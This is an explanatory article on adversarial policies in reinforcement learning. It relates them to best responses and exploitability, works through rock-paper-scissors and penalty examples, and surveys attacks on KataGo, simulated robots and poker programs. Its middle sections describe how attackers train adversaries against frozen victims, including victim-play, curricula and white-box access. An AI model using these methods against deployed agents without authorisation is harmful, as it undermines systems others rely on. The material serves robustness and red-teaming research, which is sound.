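# How adversarial play differs from playing optimally against a fixed opponent

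## The question and the game theory it needs

An adversarial policy is a way of acting that makes one particular agent fail. The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. An attacker picks a trained agent, such as a simulated footballer or a Go program, and trains a second agent in the same environment until it reliably beats the first. Researchers call the first agent the *victim* and the second the *adversary*.

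Most earlier attacks on such agents interfered directly with what the agent observes, for instance by adding faint noise to its camera image. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) objected that real attackers seldom have that kind of access. A pedestrian can change a self-driving car's camera image by walking in front of the car, but cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. A trader can add orders to a rival program's data feed by sending them to an exchange, but cannot rewrite anybody else's orders. Gleave and colleagues therefore limited their adversary to actions any other player could take, so that it affects the victim only through the world they share.

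They also assumed that the victim has stopped learning. Developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults, and an attacker with a copy of the frozen model can play against it repeatedly. The attacker's goal is then to find the policy that maximises the adversary's discounted sum of rewards against this fixed victim.

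Game theorists already call that a *best response*, which *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) defines as "simply a policy that maximizes return against a fixed policy". The two definitions cover the same policies. Neither refers to confusion, trickery or mistakes, and a chess player who prepares perfectly for one opponent's habits would satisfy both.

Researchers also use this procedure to measure how well an agent plays, with no interest in attacking it. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) presents it as a standard measure and applies it to Solly, a program that plays Liar's Poker. The team froze Solly at several points in its training and trained best-response agents against the frozen copies. Those agents won about 1.0 units a round against a copy trained for 10,000 steps, but only about 0.25 against more advanced copies.

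What, if anything, does the word "adversarial" add? There are three places to look.

- **The goal.** An attacker might want the victim to do badly, which need not be the same as wanting to do well. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, use "adversarial" for objectives that explicitly reward one agent for lowering another agent's reward.
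- **The way the win comes about.** Gleave and colleagues claimed that their simulated robots won by confusing the victim, and that they had not become strong opponents in general.
- **The winner's record against everyone else.** Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked the Go program KataGo. They wrote that if somebody merely found a cheaper way to train a stronger Go player, they would hesitate to call the result an attack.

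None of these appears in the line that defines the attacker's goal. The question here is whether any of them is part of what the term means, and stating it precisely requires a little game theory.

### Policies, games and best responses

A *policy* is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, for each observation or for each history of play. If the policy depends on history rather than only on the present situation, the agent can respond to what its opponent did ten moves ago, and the opponent can use that to its advantage.

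The usual model of two agents in one environment is the *two-player Markov game*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a rule that gives the probability of each next state once both players have acted, and a reward function for each player. Go and a penalty shootout between two robots are both examples. Each player tries to maximize its discounted sum of rewards, in which a reward *t* steps in the future is multiplied by γ<sup>t</sup>, with γ a little below 1. Gleave and colleagues used γ = 0.99 in their experiments.

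In a *zero-sum* game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Every other game is *general-sum*. Football and Go are zero-sum if only the result counts, but driving is general-sum because both drivers lose in a collision. The distinction determines whether including the attacker's goal in a definition makes any difference. In a zero-sum game, raising the adversary's reward is the same as lowering the victim's, so an attacker who wants to harm the victim and one who only wants to win will train identical policies. Lauffer and colleagues make this point formally and show that the two goals differ in general-sum games. Gleave and colleagues studied only zero-sum games for a related reason. In a collaborative game such as driving, even an optimal policy may be exploitable, so beating it would not show that it was flawed.

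The adversary's policy is π<sub>α</sub>, the victim's is π<sub>ν</sub>, and U<sub>α</sub>(π<sub>α</sub>, π<sub>ν</sub>) is the adversary's expected discounted reward when the two play each other. A best response to π<sub>ν</sub> is any policy π<sub>α</sub> that maximizes U<sub>α</sub>(π<sub>α</sub>, π<sub>ν</sub>) with π<sub>ν</sub> held fixed. Several policies may tie for the maximum.

### What a player can guarantee

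A best response is optimal against one opponent. People also call a player "optimal" if nobody can beat it, and the two senses are easy to confuse.

The unbeatable kind of optimality starts from the idea of a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of policies such that neither player can gain by changing policy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, equilibrium policies are also the policies that do best against the worst possible opponent. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, write the equality out:

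max<sub>π₁</sub> min<sub>π₂</sub> v₁(π₁, π₂) = min<sub>π₂</sub> max<sub>π₁</sub> v₁(π₁, π₂) = v₁*

Here v₁ is player 1's expected payoff. On the left, player 1 commits to a policy and player 2 picks the most damaging reply. In the middle, player 2 commits and player 1 replies. Both orders give the same number, the *minimax value* of the game. An equilibrium policy earns player 1 at least that much in expectation against any opponent.

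*Exploitability* measures how far a policy falls short of this guarantee. In the form that Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, give it, the exploitability of a victim is what a best response earns against it, minus what the best-responding player could have guaranteed anyway:

exploitability(π<sub>ν</sub>) = max<sub>π<sub>α</sub></sub> U<sub>α</sub>(π<sub>α</sub>, π<sub>ν</sub>) − v<sub>α</sub>*

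(Some definitions differ: Timbers and colleagues take a pair of policies and average the shortfall over both players.) Exploitability is zero for an equilibrium policy and positive for every other policy, because any other policy earns less against its worst opponent than an equilibrium policy guarantees.

In a zero-sum game, no adversary can earn more than the value of the game against an equilibrium player, so if an adversary does earn more, its victim was not playing an equilibrium strategy. Gleave and colleagues used this reasoning when the victim's win rate fell against their adversary, concluding that the victim and its old training partner could not have been in equilibrium. Nobody can compute the exact best response in a game as large as Go, but the amount that any trained adversary earns above the value of the game is a lower bound on the victim's exploitability.

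But exploitability doesn't show what kind of flaw a player has. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play with a program that always resigns. The strong program is obviously the better player, but the two are equally exploitable because a best response beats each of them every time. If "adversarial" is meant to describe the clever line but not the win against the program that resigns, exploitability alone can't define it.

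### Self-play, and games without a ranking

The victims in most of this literature come from *self-play*, which trains an agent against current or past copies of itself or of its training partner. One might expect this to make an agent hard to attack, since it spends its whole training facing an opponent that is trying to beat it. Theory gives some support to this expectation. Czempin and Gleave (2022) note in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* that self-play reaches a Nash equilibrium if the learning algorithm converges to a best response, but that it may never do so.

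Beating your last opponent does not necessarily make you better. A set of players is *transitive* if they can be ranked so that the higher-ranked always beats the lower-ranked. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) identifies transitivity as a hidden assumption of self-play, which takes for granted that an agent that beats its latest predecessor also beats all the earlier ones. This assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the first player always plays rock, and each new player is a best response to the previous one. The second plays paper, the third plays scissors, and the fourth plays rock again. Each new player beats the one before it, but the sequence repeats every three players, so they never improve overall.

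In an interview (Filan, 2020), the podcast host Daniel Filan asked Adam Gleave whether a good part of self-play might consist of an agent finding silly tricks against a copy of itself and then learning to resist them. Gleave had no direct evidence but expected that it does. He said self-play differs from attack training in how long an agent trains against a fixed opponent. An attacker who trains for 10 or 20 million timesteps against a frozen victim gets, in his words, "reasonably close to best response". An agent in self-play might train for something like 100,000 timesteps before both sides update, so it takes only small steps towards a better response.

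If that is right, the puzzle is harder. The same kind of update counts as practice while the opponent is still learning and as an attack once the opponent is frozen, and the longer training produces policies closer to the textbook definition of optimal play against a fixed opponent.

### A player who favours rock

A simple rock-paper-scissors example includes all of these quantities. The victim plays rock half the time, paper a quarter of the time and scissors a quarter of the time. It chooses each move independently of earlier rounds. A win is worth +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0.

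| The adversary plays | against rock (50%) | against paper (25%) | against scissors (25%) | expected reward per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | +0.25 |
| scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | −0.25 |

The victim plays rock half the time and scissors a quarter of the time, so an adversary that always plays paper earns an average of 0.50 − 0.25 = +0.25 a round. Mixing in other moves does not help, because an adversary that plays paper with probability *p* and scissors with probability *s* earns 0.25(*p* − *s*) a round, which is largest when it always plays paper.

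Playing many rounds doesn't change the answer. The victim has no memory, so the adversary's move in one round can't influence how the victim plays later. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no last round, the 0.25 a round adds up to 0.25 / (1 − 0.99) = 25. Any departure from paper lowers this total, so "always paper" is the unique best response.

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) notes that the game's only Nash equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. The game's value is 0 because neither side starts with an advantage, so the victim's exploitability is 0.25 − 0 = 0.25 per round.

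Gleave and colleagues define the attacker's goal as maximising reward against a fixed victim. "Always paper" does this, so it is an adversarial policy by their definition. This raises the question of whether it is an attack or just good play.

The goal is no help in deciding. The game is zero-sum, and a malicious opponent and a merely ambitious one would both play paper.

The adversary wins by exploiting a bias that the victim had before the first round, which suggests good play. The victim would have thrown the same mixture of moves against any opponent, so playing paper does not confuse it or lure it into anything. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* describes how competitive players of the real game similarly study an opponent's past matches for habits to exploit, and this is regarded as skill.

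If a victim remembers its opponent's moves, those moves are also inputs, and an adversary might choose them to cause a bad reply later. Gleave told Filan about early experiments on rock-paper-scissors against a recurrent neural network, which takes in the whole sequence of its opponent's moves. Other forms of memory can be exploitable too. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) describes an opponent that plays rock, then paper, then scissors in a fixed order. Over many rounds it uses each move a third of the time, exactly as the equilibrium policy does, but an adversary that knows the order wins every round. It is not obvious whether that adversary has tricked its opponent.

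The winner's record against other players, however, makes "always paper" look like an attack. Wang and colleagues treat it as a sign that an adversary is exploiting a specific weakness when the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats some third player, and the third player beats the adversary. If the third player is "always scissors", the victim beats it by 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 points a round, and "always scissors" beats "always paper" by a full point a round. This completes the cycle, and "always paper" really does exploit a specific weakness. But rock-paper-scissors has cycles built into its rules, so finding one there is much less surprising than finding one in Go, where strong players are supposed to beat weak ones.

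## Computing the best response to a frozen opponent

Finding the best reply to a player who favours rock took a few lines of arithmetic because the attacker knew the victim's probabilities and no round affected the next. An attacker facing a simulated footballer or a Go program doesn't know the probabilities, and the benefit of an action may not appear until fifty moves later. But the underlying method is the same. If the victim never changes, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment, like gravity or the shape of the board, which turns a two-player game into a decision problem for one player.

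### Putting the victim inside the environment

In the two-player Markov game, write T(s′ | s, a<sub>α</sub>, a<sub>ν</sub>) for the probability of moving from state *s* to state s′ when the adversary plays a<sub>α</sub> and the victim plays a<sub>ν</sub>. The adversary doesn't control a<sub>ν</sub>. But a victim with a fixed policy plays each a<sub>ν</sub> in state *s* with a fixed probability, π<sub>ν</sub>(a<sub>ν</sub> | s), so the adversary can average over the victim's possible actions. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, write the average out as a sum:

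T<sub>α</sub>(s′ | s, a<sub>α</sub>) = Σ<sub>a<sub>ν</sub></sub> π<sub>ν</sub>(a<sub>ν</sub> | s) · T(s′ | s, a<sub>α</sub>, a<sub>ν</sub>)

The victim's action no longer appears on the left. The same averaging removes it from the adversary's reward:

R′<sub>α</sub>(s, a<sub>α</sub>) = Σ<sub>a<sub>ν</sub></sub> π<sub>ν</sub>(a<sub>ν</sub> | s) · R<sub>α</sub>(s, a<sub>α</sub>, a<sub>ν</sub>)

(If the reward also depends on the next state, average over that too.) What remains is a set of states, one player's actions, a probability for each next state and a reward. This is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, the standard single-agent problem in reinforcement learning. Its solution satisfies the Bellman equation:

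V(s) = max<sub>a<sub>α</sub></sub> [ R′<sub>α</sub>(s, a<sub>α</sub>) + γ Σ<sub>s′</sub> T<sub>α</sub>(s′ | s, a<sub>α</sub>) V(s′) ]

V(s) is the highest expected return the adversary can get from state *s* onwards, and a policy that picks a maximising action in every state is a best response. Such a policy never needs to randomise, because it can pick either action when two tie. An equilibrium player of rock-paper-scissors has to randomise because an opponent could exploit any fixed choice, but a frozen victim doesn't adapt to what the adversary does.

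In a small game with known probabilities, the attacker could solve this equation directly. Gleave and colleagues point out that knowing the rules of the game isn't enough, because T<sub>α</sub> also depends on the victim's policy. Their attacker can only watch how the victim acts, so it has to learn by playing.

### A penalty contest with two spots

In this invented example, which is small enough to solve by hand, a kicker (the victim) and a goalkeeper (the adversary) play an endless series of penalties. Both pick left or right at the same moment. The goalkeeper earns +1 for diving to the side of the kick and −1 for diving to the other side, and the kicker earns the opposite. The kicker shoots from one of two spots, the centre or the wing. If a kick from the centre goes left and the goalkeeper dives right, the next kick is from the wing. Otherwise, the next kick is from the centre.

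The frozen kicker shoots left 55% of the time from the centre and always shoots left from the wing. Putting those probabilities into the formulas gives the goalkeeper's MDP:

| Spot | Goalkeeper dives | Expected reward | Next kick |
|---|---|---|---|
| centre | left | 0.55 − 0.45 = +0.10 | centre |
| centre | right | 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10 | wing (55%) or centre (45%) |
| wing | left | +1 | centre |
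| wing | right | −1 | centre |

Take γ = 0.9. A goalkeeper who always dives left never leaves the centre and earns 0.10 / (1 − 0.9) = 1 in total. The alternative is to dive right at the centre and left on the wing, which gives two equations:

V(centre) = −0.10 + 0.9 [0.55 V(wing) + 0.45 V(centre)]

V(wing) = 1 + 0.9 V(centre)

The solution is V(centre) ≈ 2.64 and V(wing) ≈ 3.38. Diving right on the wing would give up a guaranteed save for no gain, so this second policy is the best response.

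Either player can guarantee an expected total of 0 by tossing a coin before each kick, so the value of the game is 0 and the kicker's exploitability from the centre is 2.64. A goalkeeper who considered only the next kick would dive left and gain less than half of that. The best-responding goalkeeper dives the wrong way at the centre more often than not. It loses 0.10 on average on each kick there, but gains a 55% chance of a certain save later.

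### What has to stay fixed

The derivation assumed that the victim's action probabilities depend only on the current state. Freezing a neural network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) doesn't guarantee this. Of the 11 victims that Gleave and colleagues attacked, 10 were LSTMs, networks that carry memory from one moment to the next. Such a victim may act differently in identical positions, depending on what happened earlier.

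The remedy is to replace the state *s* with the pair (*s*, *h*), where *h* is the victim's memory or, if the adversary can't observe that, the whole history of the game so far. Because the victim updates its memory by a fixed rule, the current pair and the adversary's action determine the probabilities for the next pair, and the reduction works as before. For example, playing against someone who cycles through rock, paper and scissors is an MDP with three states, one for each place in the cycle. The method is harder to apply in practice because the adversary usually has to guess *h* from what it has seen.

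A victim still counts as a fixed opponent if it plays randomly, as in the kicker example, or searches before it moves. A Go program that examines 800 positions before each move still chooses that move by a fixed rule.

The attacker also needs to be able to start over against the same victim, and a frozen victim allows this because it retains nothing from one game to the next. Gleave told Filan that he had some sympathy for the victims. He said that if somebody could give him retrograde amnesia and keep playing chess against him, they would probably find a move that reliably made him do something stupid.

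### Victims that adapt

Suppose instead that the victim remembers earlier games and changes how it plays. Nguyen-Tang and Arora, in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, analyse this case, though they call the attacker the "learner" and the adapting victim the "adversary". In game *t*, the victim chooses its policy by a rule f<sub>t</sub> that takes in the attacker's policies in games 1 to *t*. They measure how well the attacker does by its *policy regret* over T games:

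PR(T) = max<sub>π</sub> Σ<sub>t</sub> V(π, f<sub>t</sub>(π, …, π)) − Σ<sub>t</sub> V(π<sub>t</sub>, f<sub>t</sub>(π<sub>1</sub>, …, π<sub>t</sub>))

The first sum is what the attacker would have earned by using the best single policy in every game, with the victim reacting to *that* policy. The second is what it actually earned. A more common measure, external regret, holds the victim's actual replies fixed in both sums, so it leaves out how the victim would have reacted to a different policy.

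Nguyen-Tang and Arora then prove how badly this can go:

- **Unlimited memory.** For any attacker, there is a game and a victim for which policy regret grows in proportion to the number of games, so the attacker never catches up. The proof uses a victim that remembers the attacker's policy in the first game. Imagine a victim that plays badly forever if the attacker happens to open with one particular policy, and perfectly forever if it doesn't. An attacker who guesses wrong in game 1 can't go back.
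- **Arbitrary change.** A victim that ignores the attacker but changes its policy from game to game can force the attacker to play a number of games that grows exponentially with the length of each game.
- **A fixed rule for reacting.** Suppose the victim always reacts in the same way to the attacker's current policy. The attacker may still have to try a large share of the policies available to it. With two actions, ten states and ten steps there are 2<sup>100</sup> deterministic ones.

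In the last case, two almost identical policies can get completely different replies, so the attacker learns nothing about one from trying the other. Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore assume that the victim is consistent, meaning that its replies agree wherever two of the attacker's policies agree. Regret then grows only with the square root of the number of games, so the average regret per game shrinks towards zero. These worst-case theorems show that some adaptive victims are hopeless to attack, but a typical learning victim may be much easier.

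What if the victim only drifts a little? Bui and colleagues prove a bound for this. Let Y\* be what a best response earns against the original victim, and Y(ε) what a best response earns against the least favourable victim within a distance ε of it. (The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.) Then

|Y(ε) − Y\*| ≤ γ √(2 ln 2) · max|Δr| · √ε / (1 − γ)²

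where Δr is the adversary's reward minus the victim's at a single step. The gap does go to zero as the drift does. But (1 − γ)² is tiny when γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.99 and Δr between −1 and 1, no two totals can differ by more than 200 anyway, and the bound only drops below 200 when ε is under about 0.0003. That is roughly the distance between a victim that picks one of two moves 50% of the time and one that picks it 51% of the time.

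The theorem also leaves out the attacker's main worry, which is how well the old best response does against a new victim when the attacker can't retrain. Bui and colleagues give the example of a victim that always plays rock during training, which teaches the adversary to play paper, and then switches to scissors, so that the adversary loses every round. Y is the same for both victims because it measures how beatable each one is when the attacker trains afresh, and the best response to either wins every round.

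Engineers can deliberately design a victim to adapt. In *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) give the victim a small set of policies. It picks one at random at the start of each game, and gradually becomes more likely to pick those that have earned more reward. Their attacker tampers with the victim's observations, which an adversary in a shared environment can't do, but the defence doesn't depend on the attack taking that form. They prove that the victim's average reward per game falls short of that of the best policy in its set by at most 2H√(K ln K / T), for K policies, T games and H steps a game with rewards between 0 and 1. With five policies, this bound takes about 3,200 games to fall to a tenth of the maximum reward per game. The victim may well adapt faster, but the guarantee still allows an attacker many games in which to exploit it.

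A victim that updates its weights across games still follows a fixed rule. An attacker could recover an MDP by treating the whole series as one long game and including the victim's current weights in the state. Whether the victim counts as frozen depends partly on what the attacker can reset, because the attacker would need to replay the entire series from the beginning thousands of times.

### What the attacker can see

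Gleave and colleagues gave their attacker *black-box* access, which let it play against the victim any number of times and see the victim's actions, but not the victim's weights or internal calculations. Wang and colleagues assumed *gray-box* access, which lets the attacker run the victim's network on any input without reading the weights. Anyone with a copy of a Go program has at least this much access. With it, the attacker can check what the victim would do in positions that haven't come up yet.

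With *white-box* access, the attacker can also read the network's internal values. Casper, Killian and colleagues tested how much this helps in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (2022), using a simulated football game where each agent controls a team of eleven. They trained adversaries against 20 victims for 50 million timesteps. Some adversaries saw only the game. Others also received, at every step, the victim's action probabilities, its estimate of how well it was doing, its internal activations, or all three. The adversaries that saw the activations did as well after 5 million steps as those that saw only the game did after 50 million, and they finished with higher scores.

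The white-box adversaries probably reached higher final scores because the black-box adversaries were still well short of a best response after 50 million steps. White-box access can't raise the score of a true best response, because everything extra that the white-box adversaries saw was a function of the game state, which the black-box adversaries also saw.

If the adversary could see a move that the victim had already drawn at random, it would win every round of rock-paper-scissors, even against an equilibrium player. Its winnings would no longer be evidence of a flaw in the victim's policy.

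Black-box attackers can partly compensate for their lack of access by building a model of the victim. Bui and colleagues train a second network, the imitator, to copy the victim from its recorded play, and give the adversary the imitator's prediction of the victim's next action. The benefit seems to depend on the game. Compared with an earlier method that had a similar objective but no imitator, the basic version of their method raised the adversary's win rate from 36% to 73% in simulated sumo between humanoid robots. The win rate rose from 80% to 85% in a robot penalty shootout, but fell from 68% to 58% in a game where one robot tries to block another's path.

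### Searching with the victim's moves in the tree

In Go, the strongest attacks add search to learning. They adapt the method of AlphaZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi through self-play. Its neural network produces probabilities for the next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. To choose a move, the program builds a tree of possible continuations. It repeatedly follows moves from the current position, preferring those that the network rates highly, that have turned out well so far or that it has seldom tried. When it reaches a position outside the tree, it adds the position, has the network evaluate it, and uses the result to revise its estimates for every position along the path. After a set number of repetitions, it plays the move that looks best. Training then adjusts the network to predict the outcome of the search and the winner of the game.

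An ordinary program uses its own network for both sides of the search tree, which makes sense in self-play. An attacker that did the same would plan against an opponent who plays as it does, and would discard any trap that only its actual victim falls into.

Timbers and colleagues avoid this in an algorithm called ISMCTS-BR, which learns an *approximate best response*. Like Wang and colleagues, they use the victim's own policy for the victim's turns in the tree. This applies the reduction to an MDP inside the search, since the attacker chooses only at its own turns and the victim's replies have fixed probabilities. According to Wang and colleagues, the approximate best response won 90% of its games against a replica of AlphaZero playing Go without search, and 65% when the replica used 800 visits per move.

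Wang and colleagues call their version *Adversarial Monte Carlo Tree Search*, or A-MCTS. The variants differ in how faithfully they model the victim:

- **A-MCTS-S** draws each of the victim's moves straight from its network. This is cheap, but it treats the victim as if it never searched. (A refinement, A-MCTS-S++, averages the network's output over rotations and reflections of the board, as KataGo does by default.)
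- **A-MCTS-R** runs the victim's full search at each of its turns in the tree. The model is then exact, but the cost goes up by a factor equal to the victim's search budget. Against a victim with 4,096 visits, that means 4,096 times the computation.

The accuracy of the attacker's model of the victim can matter a lot. One adversary, trained only against victims that didn't search, played KataGo with 8 visits and won 15% of games using A-MCTS-S and 88% using the more accurate A-MCTS-R. Wins with the less accurate model are still real, because the attacker uses the model only for planning and always plays against the actual victim.

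Wang and colleagues call the training procedure *victim-play*. The adversary plays against the frozen victim but learns only from positions where it is the adversary's turn, since learning from the victim's turns would teach it to imitate the victim. Its network starts from random values because it couldn't copy the victim's weights with only gray-box access, and because Wang and colleagues wanted it to explore for weaknesses rather than simply become a stronger Go player.

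A random network loses practically every game against KataGo, so at first there are no wins to learn from. Part of the solution is KataGo's training method, which also has the network predict things like who will own each point on the board, and it can learn those from lost games. The rest is a *curriculum*, a series of frozen victims that are each a little harder to beat than the last. KataGo's developers have published copies of the program from throughout its training, so the adversary can start against an early, weaker one. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to a later copy, and then to victims that search more deeply. Timbers and colleagues' curriculum varies only the amount of search.

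The robot experiments needed none of this. Gleave and colleagues used an ordinary learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, which makes actions more likely when they lead to better results than expected and keeps each update small. The adversary received a reward only at the end of each game. Gleave told Filan that he hadn't expected this to work against a skilled victim without a curriculum, but that his co-author Michael Dennis had insisted on trying it. Training one adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores.

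### Why a failed attack proves little

The Bellman equation describes the best of all possible policies. Training searches only the policies that one network can represent, in small steps that each seem to be an improvement. It therefore finds at most a *local* best response, a policy that no small change would improve.

The penalty contest shows how an attacker can get stuck. Suppose the goalkeeper starts by diving left at the centre and right on the wing. It earns 1 in total and never sees a kick from the wing, so it has no reason to change what it would do there. If it tries diving right at the centre, it reaches the wing, dives the wrong way there every time, and its total falls to about −4. Changing only one of the two choices either makes no difference or lowers the total, so the goalkeeper would have to change both at once to reach 2.64.

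Something similar happened with the robots. Gleave told Filan that his team also tried starting the attack from the victim's normal opponent, which already won many of its games. Further training brought no improvement, while training from random values found policies that won far more often. The random start was less successful in humanoid sumo, where Gleave and colleagues' adversaries won 62% and 45% of their games against two of the victims. Existing opponents did better against those victims, so the adversaries can't have been best responses.

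A trained adversary's payoff above the value of the game is therefore only a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. An attack may fail because the victim is sound or because the search was poor, and the payoff alone isn't enough to determine which.

Some weaknesses may be out of reach for any search of this kind. Gleave described to Filan a contrived victim that plays perfectly unless it recognises one particular opponent, in which case it resigns. A best response to this victim wins every game. But an attacker that hasn't come across the behaviour that triggers the resignation gets no signal that it is getting closer, and could train for years without finding it.

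### Long attacks and short steps

Self-play uses the same kind of update as an attack but changes its target much sooner. An agent in self-play also begins with all of its opponent's blind spots, because the opponent is a copy of it, whereas an adversary that starts from random values doesn't inherit them. If neither copy can exploit a weakness, nothing in training pushes either one to fix it. Gleave made the same point to Filan about the robots that trained in pairs, since two agents that only play each other can come to share a blind spot.

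Gleave told Filan he expected self-play to consist partly of finding silly tricks and learning to resist them. If he is right, the training signal is noisy, because some updates make the agent better in general while others fit it to its current opponent. One could test this by checking after each update whether the agent had improved against a varied panel of opponents or only against the current one.

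Gleave's conjecture would fit with Wang and colleagues' expectation that self-play would already have removed most of the easily discovered exploits in KataGo. The remaining weaknesses would be those that an attacker doesn't find in a short run from a familiar starting point but sometimes finds in a long run from an unfamiliar one.

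## How much a player gives up by exploiting one opponent

The longer an attacker trains against one frozen victim, the more closely its policy fits that victim, which can leave the attacker open to exploitation by other opponents. An equilibrium player avoids this danger by playing the same way against everyone. Many policies lie between equilibrium play and the full best response, and the victim that favours rock is simple enough to show how much a player gives up with each one.

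### From equilibrium to best response

Suppose the adversary plays paper with probability *w* and otherwise picks at random from all three moves. The random moves break even on average against any opponent. Playing paper gains an average of 0.25 points a round against the victim but loses 1 point a round to an opponent who always plays scissors. The adversary therefore gains an average of 0.25*w* points a round against the victim and risks losing an average of *w* points a round to another opponent.

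| *w* | How often it plays paper | Earns from the victim | Loses to its worst opponent | Most that any policy can earn at that risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 47% | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.188 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |

The top row is equilibrium play and the bottom row is the best response. With this kind of mixture, doubling the winnings doubles the risk. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) treats such mixtures as a baseline to improve on, and the last column shows how much improvement is possible. The better policies play less scissors, the worst move against this victim, and keep rock as protection against an opponent who answers paper with scissors. For example, playing rock a third of the time and paper two thirds earns 0.167 and risks 0.333. This policy plays paper as often as the *w* = 0.5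 mixture does, but earns more and risks less.

A policy is *ε-safe* if its exploitability is at most ε. The last column gives the earnings of the best ε-safe policy for each level of risk. According to Johanson and Bowling, the original method for finding such policies was too slow for large games, and its inventors had applied it only to rock-paper-scissors.

### Restricted Nash response

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, found a way to do this for poker. They imagine a player who has a model of an opponent, perhaps from an earlier version of the same program, and expects the new version to play 75% of hands the same way. The player doesn't know how the opponent will play the other 25%, so it assumes the opponent will play them in whatever way hurts it most.

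This describes a new game, in which the opponent has to follow the model with probability *p* and can otherwise play however it likes. The player's equilibrium policy in the new game is a *restricted Nash response*. When *p* = 0 it is ordinary equilibrium play, and when *p* = 1 it is a best response to the model. In between, the free part of the opponent does as much damage as it can, so the player is in effect maximising

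*p* × (earnings against the model) − (1 − *p*) × (exploitability)

No policy with the same exploitability or less can earn more against the model than a restricted Nash response, because such a policy would score higher in the restricted game. Johanson and colleagues prove this, so a restricted Nash response is always a best ε-safe policy for some ε.

Against the victim that favours rock, the formula gives only three different answers, apart from ties at the boundaries. Up to a risk of 1/3, the adversary can shift weight from scissors to paper, and each extra point of risk adds half a point of winnings. This is worth doing only if 0.5*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, so the adversary should play the equilibrium if its trust in its model, *p*, is below 2/3. Past that risk, it has no scissors left to give up, so playing more paper means playing less rock, and each extra point of risk adds only an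 eighth of a point. The adversary should therefore play rock a third of the time and paper two thirds if *p* is between 2/3 and 8/9, and always play paper if *p* is higher.

A competitor who might meet a slightly different opponent tomorrow has a reason to set *p* below 1, but an attacker with a copy of a frozen victim does not, because its model of the victim is exact.

### What this costs in poker

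Johanson and colleagues tested both kinds of response in two-player limit Texas Hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. They measured winnings in millibets (thousandths of the smaller bet) per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750 millibets per hand. The full game has about 9 × 10<sup>17</sup> states, too many to compute an exact best response. Instead, they typically recorded 5 million hands of a program's play, built a model of the program in a simplified game, and computed the best response to that model. They then computed restricted responses, choosing *p* so that their exploitability was close to 100.

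The table shows how much each response won from its target and its average result against all seven targets and CFR5, a program that plays close to equilibrium.

| Target | CFR5 wins from target | Best response wins from target | Best response's average | Restricted response wins from target | Restricted response's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 330 | −14 | 234 | 57 |
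| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| S1239 | 70 | 106 | 3 | 111 | 59 |
| S1399 | 68 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 |
| S2298 | 17 | 33 | 2 | 31 | 54 |

Every best response beat its own target, but most of them lost money overall. The restricted responses gave up a lot against the two weakest programs, A60 and A80, and much less against most of the others. None of them lost more than 45 millibets a hand to anybody, while the best response to A60 lost 701 to A80. (Against S1239 the restricted response even won slightly more than the "best" one, which is possible because both came from an imperfect model.)

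S1239 and S1399 came from the same algorithm and differed only in how long it had run. But the best response to S1399 won only 75 from S1239, about 30% less than the 106 won by the best response to S1239. With restricted responses, the gap was only 6.

A restricted response still depends on how accurate its model of the opponent is. Johanson and Bowling tested the method on an aggressive program similar to one called Orange. As *p* rose, the responses did better against the model but worse against the program itself. With fewer than 100,000 recorded games, raising *p* made the responses more exploitable and less profitable. Recordings of the program playing itself were useless, because it avoided large parts of the game and the model's predictions there were guesses. Johanson and Bowling solved this by setting *p* separately for each situation, according to how often they had seen the opponent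 in it. Where they had no observations, they set *p* to zero, so the response was computed against a worst-case opponent.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

All of these policies accept some risk from the start. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) asked whether a player can exploit an opponent over repeated games and still expect at least what equilibrium play guarantees. They had earlier conjectured that this was impossible, but they disproved the conjecture.

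In *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, Jeary and Turrini (2023) explain that safe exploitation is possible when the opponent gives a *gift*, meaning that it plays a policy that isn't a best response to some equilibrium policy of the player's. An equilibrium player then earns more than the value of the game without trying to exploit the opponent, and can safely risk the surplus.

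Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every reply to the equilibrium policy earns 0 and so is a best response. The victim that favours rock loses nothing to an equilibrium player, so an adversary must risk a loss to profit from its bias. The penalty contest has no gifts either, and the risk there is large. The best-responding goalkeeper would lose every kick and score −10 in total against a kicker who shot left from the centre and right from the wing.

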